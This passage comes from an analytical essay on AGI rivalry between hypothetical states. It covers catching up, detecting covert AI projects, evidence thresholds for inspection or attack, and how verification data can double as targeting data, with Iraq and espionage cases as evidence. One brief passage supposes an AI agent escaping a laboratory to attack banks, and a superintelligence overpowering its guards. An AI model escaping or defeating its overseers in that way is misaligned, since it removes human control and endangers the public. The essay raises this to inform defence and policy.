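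Defenders of preparation answer that a decisive lead is far from certain. Writing in 2025, Mueller didn't expect AGI before the 2030s, and he thought major economies and armed forces would then need more than a few years to adopt it widely. Vaynman and Volpe expect the major powers to reach important milestones at nearly the same time. An expert in The Cipher Brief's *The AI Race Won't Be Won by the Best Model* says a three-month lead in models can disappear if the other side's armed forces are quicker to put AI to use.

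Fearon argues that an attacker trying to disarm a well-prepared nuclear state would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers and hidden warheads at almost the same moment, without ever being able to rehearse the whole operation. If the operation depended on 1,000 independent steps, each 99.9% reliable, all of them would succeed only 37% of the time. The defender could also add decoys, or choose hiding places at random so that even a superintelligence would struggle to predict them. Fearon also points to North Korea, which the United States has been unable to coerce into giving up its nuclear weapons despite enormous economic and military superiority.

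This is a good answer for the United States and China, but it is much less reassuring for a country with no nuclear weapons or protector. It also doesn't rule out serious losses short of conquest. Fearon accepts that better targeting could help the first country that exploits it to seize disputed territory, for example in a Chinese attack on Taiwan. Frelinger and Mueller's countermeasures would be most useful in such cases, where a lead in AI matters but isn't decisive.

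The harm of war is also much less speculative, since even a limited strike would kill people and could escalate between nuclear powers. This argument is persuasive if the danger is that Boria might gain an uncertain advantage, but if the danger is extinction, the choice again depends on whether an attack would reduce it.

Loss of control is a harder problem for both proposals. Good computer security might contain an AI agent that escaped from a Borian laboratory and attacked Arden's banks, but it would be a poor defence against a superintelligence that could defeat the people and systems guarding against it. Mazarr includes research on keeping AI under control in resilience, but Arden's research would prevent a Borian accident only if Boria used the results. So Arden would have good reason to share its safety methods, even while keeping its most capable models secret.

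### The beliefs on which the choice depends

A government should be more willing to rely on preparation if it holds the beliefs in the middle column below. The beliefs in the right-hand column give it reason to seek an enforceable limit or, if that fails, to consider stopping the rival's project.

| Question | Preparation is likely to help if | Preparation is likely to fail if |
|---|---|---|
| Can the follower catch up? | The gap stays at a few months, or copying closes it | The leader's AI improves itself faster than anyone can follow |
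| How soon does a lead bring power? | Factories, armies and companies need years to use it | It works almost at once, for instance through cyberattacks |
| Can defences survive? | Nuclear forces and essential services keep working | One attack could disable them all |
| Can the leader control its AI? | Accidents stay small enough to recover from | A single accident could be final |

The answers may differ by field. Arden might have years to respond to a rival's better factories but only weeks to respond to its better hacking, so it could rely on preparation for the first and still want a strict agreement on the second. CNAS also combines approaches, recommending both programmes to cushion AGI's effects on society and an exercise on when to intervene against China.

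The experts also disagree about timing. Brundage predicted in 2025 that by the end of 2027 computers would do almost every economically valuable computer-based task better and more cheaply than people. That would leave much less time to prepare than Mueller expected. But Brundage also thought that other states would not be far behind the United States, so a short timeline doesn't by itself imply a decisive lead.

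Leaders act on their beliefs about first-mover advantage, whether or not they are true. In the exercises, Predd and colleagues found that participants who saw falling behind China as the greater threat wanted to counter its progress or speed up American work. Those more worried about safety were willing to give up some advantage to reach an understanding with China. Participants also wanted the government to be able to judge quickly whether AGI would bring a lasting lead.

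Arden can begin collecting evidence on that question before anyone builds superintelligence. When Boria releases a better model, analysts can record how long Arden's companies take to match it and how long Boria's armed forces take to do anything new with it. If Arden's companies keep catching up faster and Boria's armed forces remain slow to use new models, preparation looks sensible. If Boria's lead begins to grow with each new model, Arden should stop assuming that it can catch up later.

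## Can a dangerous project be recognised in time?

Arden can measure how quickly it catches up with a Borian model only after Boria has released that model. A secret project may release nothing until it has succeeded, so a state that hopes to stop one has to recognise it while work is under way. In August 2025 Jason Ross Arnold argued in AI Frontiers that the United States and China would struggle to do this. Arnold was criticising MAIM, but inspectors looking for an undeclared site and analysts deciding which defences to build face the same difficulty.

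### Arnold's four problems

Agencies tend to watch chips, computing power and data centres because these are the easiest parts of a project to see. The first problem Arnold raises is that they are poor indicators of progress towards superintelligence. A better algorithm, a new model architecture or a way of learning from less data could matter just as much without requiring a new building.

Progress may also come in bursts, leaving outsiders very little time to notice a breakthrough and respond. In the extreme case, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom called a "fast takeoff", AI would far surpass human ability within minutes, hours or days. If two rivals both expect so little warning, each may be tempted to attack on weak evidence because it assumes the other is thinking the same way.

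The work is also dispersed. Arnold counts at least a dozen American laboratories developing frontier models, and an agency would have to follow all of them, some across several sites. China probably has the easier task, since American laboratories are less secure and easier to infiltrate than Chinese ones. But leading Chinese companies often publish their models' weights, which American analysts can examine.

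Finally, espionage can cause escalation. Files that show how far a rival has got can also help the spying state catch up, so the rival has good reason to treat any intrusion as theft. It may respond by tightening secrecy and spreading false information that understates its progress, and the spying state will then know less than before.

Hendrycks and Khoja's reply, that poor visibility would endanger rivals with or without MAIM, is fair. But it widens the problem without solving it.

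### The surprise over DeepSeek

Arnold's main example is DeepSeek-R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. It came close to the best American models, apparently at a much lower cost, and technology shares fell sharply. Arnold quotes a Cipher Brief article reporting that senior officials from the Biden and Trump administrations said they were surprised, which suggests that American agencies had not warned them.

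Satellites would have been little help in detecting DeepSeek's work on R1. The company built R1 on an earlier model, V3, which it trained on 2,048 of Nvidia's H800 chips, according to its own *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025). That many chips of this kind draw about 2.5 megawatts, less than 1% of the power that the Borian complex could use. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) puts V3's training at 2.788 million chip-hours, or about 57 days on that many chips. Llama 3.1 405B, from the American company Meta, performed about as well as V3 or worse, but its training took 30.84 million hours on better chips.

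But DeepSeek had released V3 and a detailed technical report in December 2024, a month before the surprise, so anyone who read the report could have seen how far the company had come. The episode shows that hardware is a poor guide to progress, as Arnold says, but it is weaker evidence that agencies can't observe progress at all, because they had missed, or failed to pass on, a public report. A state project aimed at dominance, however, would not publish its methods.

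Some people doubt DeepSeek's figures, and the cost of a final training run leaves out the experiments that came before it. Chips still mattered to the company. Its chief executive said that money had never been the problem, but that export bans on advanced chips were. A national count of chips can therefore help Arden estimate what Boria could attempt, even if Arden can't use it to predict which company will make the next advance.

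### How little compute research can need

If a laboratory can find better algorithms with very few chips, counting chips won't reveal the search. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) tried to measure how many chips such discoveries require. For each of 36 pre-training innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, he estimated the hardware and total computation used for the experiments in the paper that introduced it.

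Scher cites a finding that about half of the AI innovations examined needed no more than the computing power of eight H100 chips. Eight H100s draw roughly ten kilowatts, about as much as four electric kettles. One of the innovations was the transformer, the architecture behind today's language models. Its inventors trained all their models for the paper that introduced it on a single machine with eight older chips. Scher calls clusters of this size "effectively undetectable".

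Research needs are growing, though. Among innovations that used a significant amount of computation, the amount grew about 2.5-fold a year, and hardware needs roughly doubled. If this continued until 2028, the typical innovation would take about 1,000 H100s. Those would draw only a little over a megawatt, far too little for a satellite analyst to pick out.

Barnett probably underestimates how much hardware research needs. Papers seldom describe failed experiments, and the first paper on an idea often leaves full-scale tests to others. The sample also leaves out the private methods of companies such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which may need more hardware. But researchers with few chips would use them more carefully, so a covert project might manage with less than these papers used. The finding is best read as a warning about early ideas, and it doesn't show that anyone could build a frontier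 system with eight chips.

Training data is even harder to monitor. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models using combinations of each year's best public methods and data. Between 2019 and 2025, better data made training about 12 times as efficient, and better models made it 3.7 times as efficient. Their tests were tiny by frontier standards, and the balance may differ in large runs. If it doesn't, an agency that knew about every chip and algorithm in Boria, but not the data, would still have missed most of the improvement in training efficiency.

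### How much a frontier model needs

Outsiders usually have to guess how much compute goes into a finished model. In December 2026, the developer Anthropic disclosed that it had trained most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10^26 operations (Kaplan, 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). Public estimates had typically been too high.

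At least one outside estimate of an AI project's compute has needed a large correction. In a LessWrong discussion started by backslashN (2026), *backslashN's Shortform*, Vladimir Nesov halved his estimate of the compute used for the first models in one Claude family, from about 50,000 H100s' worth to 25,000. Nesov was studying a company that sells its models openly and has good reason to talk about them, so a foreign agency would probably make larger errors when estimating a secret state project.

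A run of 10^26 operations would take about 29,000 H100s 100 days, assuming the chips achieve 40% of their theoretical speed. One complex could hold them all and draw less than 40 megawatts. Boria could also train the model across several smaller sites. If this added 30% to the work, eight clusters of 5,000 chips would be enough, each using about as much electricity as 5,500 American homes. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, a state could probably hide clusters of this size if it already had the chips, which is one reason to track chips from the factory.

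backslashN called the disclosure really bad news for agreements that rely on checking compute, and it does make a covert project look easier than many had assumed. But Kaplan said "most", which leaves room for Anthropic's strongest models to have used more. A rival that secretly matched one of this year's cheaper models would not thereby have dominated anyone. Fully automated research would also need chips to run thousands of AI researchers and their experiments, long after any single model had finished training. A project on that scale is likely to leave physical traces, although Arden would still have to distinguish them from those of a busy cloud service.

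### Could outsiders read the new yardstick?

If compute is an unreliable guide, an agency might instead measure the models it produces. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist suggested in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) that developers compare their models by pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen before. Loss is low when the model gives a high probability to each word, or fragment of a word, that comes next. Perplexity expresses the same thing on another scale. A model that gives every correct word a probability of one quarter has a perplexity of 4, and one that gives every correct word a half has a perplexity of 2.

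OpenAI published figures for 13 models, tested on code that it had kept out of their training. From these figures, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, written for the evaluation organisation METR, calculate that the logarithm of perplexity has been falling about seven times faster since February 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. A worried rival would want to know about such a change. The public could see that OpenAI's new models were improving, but learned of the acceleration nine months after it began.

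A foreign agency could hardly have measured this from outside, because it would have needed the probabilities that the model gives to a chosen text straight after pre-training. Developers seldom release their best models in that form, and the later training that turns them into assistants changes the probabilities. Pachocki acknowledged that the figures give competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand", which they presumably lacked before. However, if a company publishes a model's weights as they stood after pre-training, anyone can test the model on any text.

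A spy might still get hold of the perplexity score, since it is far smaller than a set of weights and many employees may know it. But the score means little without knowing how it was measured. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that scores vary with the test data and with how a model splits text into fragments, so an agency can't simply compare a stolen Borian score with one from Arden's own laboratories.

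An agency that relied on loss to track AI progress would have concluded that OpenAI and Anthropic had barely improved, even if its figures were perfectly accurate. Mowshowitz points out that OpenAI's loss hardly differed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, because most of the progress in that period came from later stages of training. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports a similar pattern at Anthropic, where three successive Claude Sonnet models had nearly identical loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on the company's index of capabilities.

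The sudden fall in 2026 is ambiguous in the other direction. A Borian analyst who saw it might conclude that OpenAI had automated its research. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) offers the more ordinary explanation that OpenAI had struggled to scale up pre-training for two years and then applied two years of human research all at once. The curve fits both explanations, and neither is certain.

Pretraining loss is therefore more useful to invited inspectors than to spies. Under an agreement, inspectors could test a model on an agreed text inside a secure computer, and combine the result with tests of the finished system. Radar Digital reports that Kaplan warned that a limit on pretraining alone could push developers towards more reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that pretraining loss doesn't measure.

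Even inside access can leave it unclear how much AI is accelerating a laboratory's research. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), evaluators examined confidential evidence on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it. Anthropic also withheld most of the evidence that METR found most informative from the published version, to avoid helping competitors. If invited evaluators can be unsure whether AI is transforming a laboratory's research, an agency working from intercepted messages should be very cautious about claiming that it is.

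### The record on hidden weapons

Governments have searched for secret weapons programmes for decades, and they have made both kinds of error.

The best-known false alarm is Iraq in 2003. In October 2002, American agencies judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. After the invasion, the Iraq Survey Group found no stockpiles and concluded that Iraq had ended its nuclear programme in 1991.

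Part of the case for invading Iraq in 2003 rested on high-strength aluminium tubes that Iraq had tried to buy. The CIA thought the tubes were for centrifuges, while experts at the Department of Energy correctly thought they suited artillery rockets. Arden's 230,000 chips pose the same problem, because they would suit a dangerous project and a cloud service equally well.

Because Iraq had deceived inspectors before, analysts could also treat a failed search as a sign of good concealment. On 7 March 2003 the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency told the UN Security Council that inspectors had found no evidence of a revived nuclear programme. The invasion began less than two weeks later. Saddam Hussein had added to the confusion because he wanted Iran to believe he might still have forbidden weapons. Arnold expects states to understate their progress in AI, but a weak state may prefer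 its rivals to overestimate its progress.

The agencies had made the opposite mistake about Iraq before 1991. International inspectors visited the nuclear centre at Tuwaitha twice a year and found its declared material in order, while Iraqi scientists worked on enriching uranium in other buildings at the same site. One method used large electromagnets. The United States had abandoned it after the Second World War, and analysts weren't looking for it. The target list on the eve of the war included two nuclear sites, according to the US Air Force's survey of the 1991 air campaign, but inspectors later found more than twenty.

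Missing a dangerous project and suspecting a harmless one may be connected errors. Lord Butler's 2004 official inquiry into British intelligence on Iraq noticed a tendency to overreact to earlier mistakes. An agency that has just missed one project is likely to suspect the next too readily.

The Soviet Union hid an even larger programme. It signed the 1972 convention banning biological weapons, then built up a nominally civilian organisation, Biopreparat, whose institutes employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. American officials suspected the truth, but the Soviet government blamed contaminated meat, and some Western scientists found this believable. Western governments learned the scale of the programme only after Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of the institutes, defected to Britain in 1989.

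Biopreparat, the Soviet bioweapons organisation, is the closest parallel to a covert AI project. Much of its equipment could have made vaccines, its laboratories looked civilian, and its work depended more on knowledge than on size. Satellite images could show the buildings but not their purpose. An insider did more to expose it than any image, which supports Scher's decision to put whistleblowers first.

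Intelligence agencies have had successes too. In September 2009 the American, British and French leaders exposed an enrichment plant that Iran was building inside a mountain near the city of Qom, more than two years before it began enriching uranium. Their agencies had time because such a plant takes years to build and equip. An AI project that moves into an existing data centre may give much less warning. Nobody can calculate an error rate from these cases, since they exclude every programme that was never discovered.

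### How much evidence is enough?

Arden's analysts will never be certain, so they need a way to decide how much evidence each response requires. The following numbers are illustrative.

Suppose that 5% of projects like the Borian complex are dangerous, and that an indicator, such as a sudden ban on foreign travel by the site's researchers, appears in 90% of dangerous projects and 10% of harmless ones. Out of 1,000 such projects, 50 would be dangerous and 950 harmless. The indicator would appear in 45 of the dangerous ones and 95 of the harmless ones, so a project that shows it has a 45 in 140 chance, or 32%, of being dangerous. Even if the complex showed this indicator, it would more likely be harmless than dangerous, because harmless projects are so much more common.

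A second, independent indicator of the same quality raises the probability to 81%, and a third raises it to 97%.

The probability of danger at which Arden should act depends on how much it would lose from each of two errors. Let F be the loss from acting on a false alarm and M the loss from missing a dangerous project. If the probability of danger is P, the average loss is (1 − P) × F from acting and P × M from not acting. Arden should act when the second is larger, that is, when P is greater than F/(F + M).

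| Response | F : M | Act above | Independent sightings needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request an inspection | 1 : 9 | 10% | One |
| Issue a warning | 1 : 3 | 25% | One |
| Attack | 9 : 1 | 90% | Three |

The same evidence can justify one response and not another. After seeing one indicator, Arden should ask to see inside the complex and may warn Boria, but an attack would be reckless. Seeing both indicators is still not enough to justify an attack, because about one in five projects with both would be harmless.

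The project may also finish before the evidence is complete. If sightings arrive two months apart, Arden can request an inspection after two months but can't justify an attack until six have passed. A project that needs only four months would be finished by then. This is a good reason to use mild responses early, before anyone knows whether a drastic one will be necessary.

Real indicators of a dangerous AI project may be much weaker than this one. Suppose the indicator is a very large data centre, which 90% of dangerous projects and 60% of harmless ones have. Seeing one would raise the probability that a project is dangerous from 5% to about 7%. Arden would need 13 independent indicators of that quality to pass 90%, and it is hard to think of 13 that are independent.

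### When the stakes are extreme

Now suppose Arden's leaders decide that a missed project could mean human extinction, and set the ratio of F to M at 1:100 for an attack. The threshold falls to about 1%, which is below the 5% they started with, so the rule favours attacking before they have any evidence.

States that weighed the harms this way would attack all 1,000 projects to stop the 50 dangerous ones, because 950 needless attacks would do 950 units of harm while 50 missed disasters would do 5,000. But with stakes like these, further signs of danger can't change the decision, so the argument about indicators becomes irrelevant. Any starting estimate above 1% that a project is dangerous gives the same result, and few people could show that 1% was too high for a secretive project in a hostile country.

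Only evidence of safety could still change Arden's decision. If Arden looked for the first indicator and didn't find it, the probability would drop to about 0.6%, just below the threshold. Boria would in effect have to prove its innocence. This can go badly, as it did with Iraq in 2003, because analysts who expect concealment may give a failed search no weight.

Extreme danger may not make Boria less likely to pursue a dangerous project, even though its leaders would suffer in the same catastrophe. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, Tan (2026) models a race in which a disaster would hit both sides whoever caused it. Each player counts the same harm whether it races or waits, so a larger disaster does nothing to restrain the race. This result assumes that the winner takes nearly everything and that the race has already begun. Tan contrasts it with an earlier model in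 which two states choose beforehand whether to cooperate, and restraint can hold if the danger outweighs the advantage of being first. Arden therefore can't safely assume that Boria is being careful, but it has reason to seek an agreement before a race begins.

The weakest part of the case for attack is the assumption that the attack would work. If it has only a 10% chance of stopping a dangerous project, the benefit of attacking is a tenth as large, and the threshold rises from 1% to about 9%. Arden would again need at least one sighting.

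Even this formula is too favourable to attack, because it includes the harm from attacking only when the project turns out to be harmless. A strike on a dangerous project could start the same war. If the attack causes harm F in either case, it is worthwhile only when P × the chance of success × M is greater than F. If M is 100 times F, a 10% chance of success means P must be above 10%. With a 1% chance, P would have to be above 100%, so no evidence could justify the attack.

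The 1:100 ratio may also be wrong. A nuclear war could be a catastrophe on something like the scale of the one Arden is trying to prevent, and a leader who gives full weight to the harm of extinction should do the same for nuclear war. Extreme stakes are a strong reason to spend more on monitoring and to request inspections on slight evidence.

### Counting one source twice

The rise from 32% to 81% depended on the second sighting being independent of the first. Suppose Arden's satellite agency reports unusual activity at the complex, and an allied government reports it a week later. If both reports are based on the same image, Arden learns nothing new from the second, and the probability should stay at 32%. An official who treats the reports as independent would wrongly put it at 81%.

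Indicators can overlap even when different agencies collect them. Large chip purchases, heavy electricity use and extensive cooling all follow from the existence of one big data centre, so they are not three independent pieces of evidence. Suppose that, among projects already known to have bought the chips, heavy electricity use appears in 95% of dangerous ones and 80% of harmless ones. Observing it would raise the probability that a project is dangerous from 32% to only 36%. To learn much more, Arden needs a different kind of evidence, such as an account from an engineer inside the project.

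Much of the American case that Iraq had mobile biological weapons laboratories came from one Iraqi defector in Germany, code-named Curveball. American military intelligence circulated almost 100 reports based on what he said. He later admitted that he had made the story up. Readers could easily mistake so many reports for a large body of evidence, although nearly all of it depended on whether one man was telling the truth. Before the war, German intelligence had refused to let American officers question him directly, so the people who relied most on his claims had little chance to test them.

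## Sharing information and reusing it for another purpose

If German intelligence had given the Americans access to Curveball, the Americans might have caught his lie. But a government that shares information, or lets inspectors collect it, loses control over how others use it. For example, Arden's inspectors might visit the Borian complex to check a register, and Arden's air force might later use their notes to choose a target.

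### Enough to verify, enough to attack

Both sides in an arms race could save money by agreeing to stop, yet such agreements are rare. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, think that fear of secret cheating can't fully explain this, because a state can show that it isn't cheating by allowing its rival to inspect. They ask why states so often refuse inspections.

They argue that a deal must meet two requirements. Monitoring must be likely enough to detect cheating that nobody is tempted to try it (the transparency requirement), but it must not reveal so much that the monitoring state would rather attack, or build up its own forces, than keep the deal (the security requirement). These requirements can conflict because an inspector who confirms that a base holds no forbidden weapons may also learn how to destroy it.

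As an invented example, suppose Boria would gain 40 by cheating undetected and lose 60 if caught. Cheating stops being worthwhile once the chance of detection passes 40%. Arden values the deal at 10 and an attack on the complex without information from inspections at −30. Each percentage point of detection raises the value of attacking by 0.5, because inspectors who see more of the building also learn more about how to disable it. Arden would therefore prefer to attack once the chance of detection passes 80%, so inspections that keep it between 40% and 80% would deter Boria from cheating without giving Arden reason to attack. If each percentage point added 1.25 instead, Arden would prefer to attack above 32% and Boria would still be tempted to cheat below 40%, so no level of inspection would work.

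States can avoid the problem if satellites and spies can monitor rivals well enough without inspectors. Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships, which took years to build in open shipyards, but never agreed to limit aircraft or armies. Britain opposed the inspections such limits would have needed, partly to hide that its stocks of war material were dangerously low. Inspections can therefore threaten a state by revealing weakness as well as strength. Boria might refuse an inspection because its chips are worse than Arden thinks.

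States can also redesign inspections so that they reveal less. In the early 1980s the United States proposed inspecting Soviet missile sites anywhere and at any time, then realised that it couldn't accept the same visits at its own factories. The two countries later agreed on narrower inspections for the 1987 treaty banning land-based intermediate-range missiles. At one factory, inspectors could use a sensor to check whether a departing missile was of a banned type without learning the technical details of permitted ones.

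Coe and Vaynman's three sets of cases, which include Iraq after 1991, cover almost 40% of the world's arming over two centuries. That figure measures the size of the arms races, not how much of the arming the trade-off caused. But the documents they cite, including a CIA report from 1951, show officials worrying about this problem.

### What an inspector learns in a data centre

Almost everything that would help Arden verify a limit on training runs in the Borian complex has a second use.

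| What inspectors see | Why they need it | What else Arden could do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Floor plan | To compare the halls with the register | Choose which hall to hit |
| Power and cooling records | To check that declared work adds up | Find a transformer or pump with no spare |
| Job schedule | To see how long a run lasts | Strike just before the run ends |
| Training code | To check that the run follows the rules | Copy the method |
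| Staff list | To choose people to interview | Recruit one of them as a spy |

Coe and Vaynman expect the trade-off to be worse when the activity being limited is small, quick to move or similar to civilian work, because inspectors have to look more closely. A limit on AI training has all three problems. In their chapter for Kreps and colleagues, Vaynman and Volpe place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control, because its military and civilian uses are so intertwined, and often so alike, that inspectors would have to examine both military and economic secrets.

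The trade-off also depends on what other secrets the building holds. A commercial cloud centre in a country with a free press may have few that matter to an air force, while a laboratory that also works for the army has many. Arden and Boria could begin with commercial sites and simple facts, such as the number of chips, and delay inspecting training code until they had a way to do it without copying the code. Boria might then move forbidden work to the military sites left out. Iran's 2015 nuclear agreement made a similar compromise. It provided for close monitoring of reactors and centrifuge plants but, according to Coe and Vaynman, not of the military bases where Iran had reportedly tested explosives.

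Even a sincere promise by Arden to use the floor plan only for verification might not be enough, because its current leaders can't bind the next government, which will still have the plan.

### When to reveal what an agency knows

Arden faces a different problem with information it has collected in secret. Suppose an engineer tells its agents about an unregistered hall containing 5,000 chips. To verify the agreement, Arden should tell the inspectors. To deter Boria, it should let Boria know that it has learned about the hall. If it may want to disable the hall, it should tell almost nobody, which would probably also be safer for the engineer.

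In *The Disclosure Dilemma*, Carnegie and Carson (2019) argue that states often want to expose a nuclear violation but hold back because the evidence would show how they got it. An international body that can keep secrets can solve this problem by analysing the evidence in private and acting on it without naming the source. Using data on all known cases of nuclear proliferation, Carnegie and Carson found that members shared more intelligence with the International Atomic Energy Agency after the agency became better at protecting it, and that the number of undeclared nuclear facilities fell. Other improvements in inspections may have contributed to that fall.

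Secrecy also creates problems for the inspectors. Governments that supply the tips gain some influence over where inspectors look, and the accused state can't examine the evidence against it. An AI inspectorate that relied mainly on American intelligence would find more violations in China than in the United States, regardless of how many each had committed. Acton (2014), in *International Verification and Intelligence*, accepts that sharing is risky for both intelligence agencies and inspectors but considers it critical to effective verification.

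Random visits can disguise some tips. If inspectors choose 20 of Boria's 200 registered sites by lot each month, Boria won't notice that an informer prompted one more visit. Inspectors most need tips about unregistered sites, but these are the hardest to use safely because a lottery couldn't have picked those sites. When inspectors arrive at an unregistered hall, Boria knows that somebody talked, and if only a dozen people knew about the hall, the engineer is one of twelve suspects. Arden can protect the engineer by waiting until a satellite image or an electricity bill provides another explanation for the visit, but the work continues in the meantime.

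Public exposure can also weaken an agreement. In *The Spotlight's Harsh Glare*, Carnegie and Carson argue that publicity makes cheating look more common and the cheat more threatening, and that enforcers who understand this choose carefully which violations to publicise. If Arden announced that Boria had a hidden hall, other members might start hiding their own. A private warning could deter Boria without that effect, but it would not convince the other members that Boria had cheated.

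An agency that expects to carry out sabotage has another reason to keep quiet. The software flaw that lets it read the complex's files may also let it stop the cooling system. If inspectors act on what the agency read, Boria may search for the flaw and repair it, and Arden would then lose both its access to the files and its means of sabotage.

### The inspectors in Iraq

After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council created a Special Commission (UNSCOM) to oversee the removal of Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and its longer-range missiles. Iraq said the United States was using the inspectors as spies, while the United States said Iraq's concealment made intrusive methods necessary, and both claims turned out to have some merit.

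UNSCOM's cameras monitored more than 300 sites. At first inspectors drove out to collect the tapes, but in March 1996, with Iraq's consent, they began sending the images to Baghdad by radio through relay stations. According to *U.S. Spied on Iraq Via U.N.* (Gellman, 1999), the American technicians who built the stations were intelligence operatives, and the stations contained hidden antennas that intercepted microwave messages between Iraqi commanders. These messages concerned ordinary military business and were of no use to UNSCOM. The US government chose not to tell UNSCOM's chairman about the antennas, although Gellman's sources said the CIA had notified the chairman's American deputy.

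Gellman relied on documents and anonymous officials. Rolf Ekeus, who led UNSCOM until 1997, doubted the story because Iraqi technicians were constantly taking the relay stations apart and should have noticed anything odd. The State Department would neither confirm nor deny it.

There is stronger evidence for a separate American operation. The United States intercepted Iraqi security services' radio messages, with the knowledge of UNSCOM's leaders, to learn how Iraq was hiding weapons. It gave UNSCOM the relevant parts and kept the rest. Arms Control Today's *UN Creates New Panel to Review Iraqi Disarmament* described newspaper reports that such information helped the United States choose targets for its air strikes in December 1998. American officials blamed Iraq for using the same organisations to guard both its weapons and its leader.

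That defence is partly fair, but it also explains why Saddam Hussein had reason to obstruct inspectors even when he had no weapons to hide. The office that had concealed the weapons programmes also ran his personal security, and his palaces were large enough for secret work. Inspecting either could help an assassin, and the United States was then supporting attempts to overthrow him. Coe and Vaynman, drawing on work by Gregory Koblentz, say that this fear of assassination led Iraq to block inspections, and that no evidence supports the better-known theory that Saddam was bluffing to deter Iran. American leaders mostly took the obstruction as a sign of guilt. Coe and Vaynman also argue that there would have been no war in 2003 without the trade-off. This is harder to accept, because the United States had other reasons for wanting Saddam gone.

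The officials behind the hidden antennas had considered the danger of discrediting inspections, but judged that the stakes were high and discovery unlikely. By May 1997, however, British intelligence had intercepted a message in which an Iranian agent in Baghdad reported suspicious transmissions from the UN building, and was asking the Americans about them. The officials had also weighed the risk from their own position. American military planners got the intercepts, while much of the damage would fall on later inspectors. Springer's *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime* reports that Ekeus, his successor Richard Butler and UN Secretary-General Kofi Annan all feared that the spying charges would make future agreements harder to verify.

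The inspections had already ended when the newspapers published the details, because Iraq had banned them in 1998 and the inspectors had left that December. But the revelations helped to end UNSCOM. The United Nations' *Security Council Establishes New Monitoring Commission for Iraq* (1999) records that the Security Council replaced it with a new commission, UNMOVIC, in December 1999, by 11 votes to none with four abstentions. *Development of UK strategy and options, September to November 2002*, part of the report of Britain's Iraq Inquiry, links the change to allegations of bias and spying. Iraq still refused to let inspectors in until November 2002, partly because the Council had not promised a definite end to sanctions.

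Hans Blix, who led the new commission, UNMOVIC, decided that it would accept intelligence from governments but give them nothing in return. In *Anticipating Inspections*, a June 2000 interview in Arms Control Today, he said that one officer would receive all such intelligence, that suppliers would decide whether anyone else could use it, and that he would dismiss any inspector who also worked for an intelligence agency. UNSCOM had borrowed most of its staff from governments, which went on paying them. The UN paid all of UNMOVIC's staff, using Iraqi oil revenue, and recruited about half of them directly. Americans made up only a tenth of the team of 270.

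Under these rules, only a quarter of the new team had served in UNSCOM, so the new body lacked much of UNSCOM's experience. The rules also could not remove all suspicion. When Iraq's foreign minister asked for a guarantee that there would be no spies, Blix replied that he could "never guarantee" it, according to Mail & Guardian's *Blix will try to keep spies out of his team* (2002). Blix later said Saddam's fear that inspectors' findings would become targets was valid, as Powell (2004) reports in *Seeking the Truth*.

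The State Department's spokesman argued in 1999 that the inspections in Iraq set no precedent for other countries, because the UN had imposed them, while other countries accept inspections voluntarily. But voluntary participation makes reusing inspection information for another purpose more dangerous for an AI treaty, because a country worried about this could leave or never join.

### When watching helps with copying

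Iraq mainly feared attack. A company that builds frontier AI also has to worry that a foreign agency will help its competitors, which may not require stealing much. Suppose a Borian laboratory has 20 promising ideas for a better training method, only one of which works, and each takes a month to test. The laboratory would need about ten and a half months on average to find the right one by testing them in random order. An Arden analyst who reports which idea worked tells Arden's leaders how Boria moved ahead, but also saves Arden's researchers most of that time. A report that gives only the new model's test scores would show Boria's progress while giving far less help to anyone trying to copy it.

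On 8 September 2026, CIA deputy director Michael Ellis spoke unusually openly about such spying at a cybersecurity conference in Washington. MeriTalk reported that he argued the CIA must change its targets because China has economic leverage over the United States that "wasn't present before". According to Global Times' *CIA seeks to use all aspects of spying against China* (2026), he reasoned that because the competition is economic, information held by Chinese companies working on AI, semiconductors and biotechnology can count as intelligence. The article is hostile to the CIA, but it notes that *The New York Times* also found the remarks rare.

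China's Ministry of Commerce called this "bandit logic" and told the United States to stop. Xinhua's *China slams U.S. espionage against Chinese enterprises* (2026) reports that the ministry accused Washington of double standards, since the United States has long complained of technology theft by others. The ministry also said that American agencies were treating ordinary competition as a security threat, and it threatened action under China's Counter-Espionage Law.

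American complaints about China are extensive. In June, David Shedd, a former acting head of the Defense Intelligence Agency, told a House committee that China combined hacking, human agents, academic work and investment to acquire commercial and technological secrets. *US hearing warns Chinese economic espionage now targets AI* (Magnier, 2026) reports that others at the hearing warned against treating students and researchers of Chinese descent as suspects. In September, American intelligence agencies jointly accused Chinese AI companies of stealing trade secrets on a large scale. In early December, The Jerusalem Post's *China-tied hackers use AI tool in CIA, FBI breaches* carried a Reuters summary of two newspaper reports. One said that suspected Chinese hackers had entered networks used by the CIA and FBI. The other said that security at leading AI laboratories was at or just below level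 three on a five-level scale designed by RAND. Reuters could not confirm either report, and China has usually denied such charges.

In January an American court convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets, Fox News reported. *三问美国情报头子* (2026), a Chinese commentary on the news site Ifeng, is therefore too sweeping in its objection that the United States never produces solid evidence. But the conviction doesn't show that Beijing ordered the theft, and intelligence agencies seldom publish the evidence behind their broader accusations.

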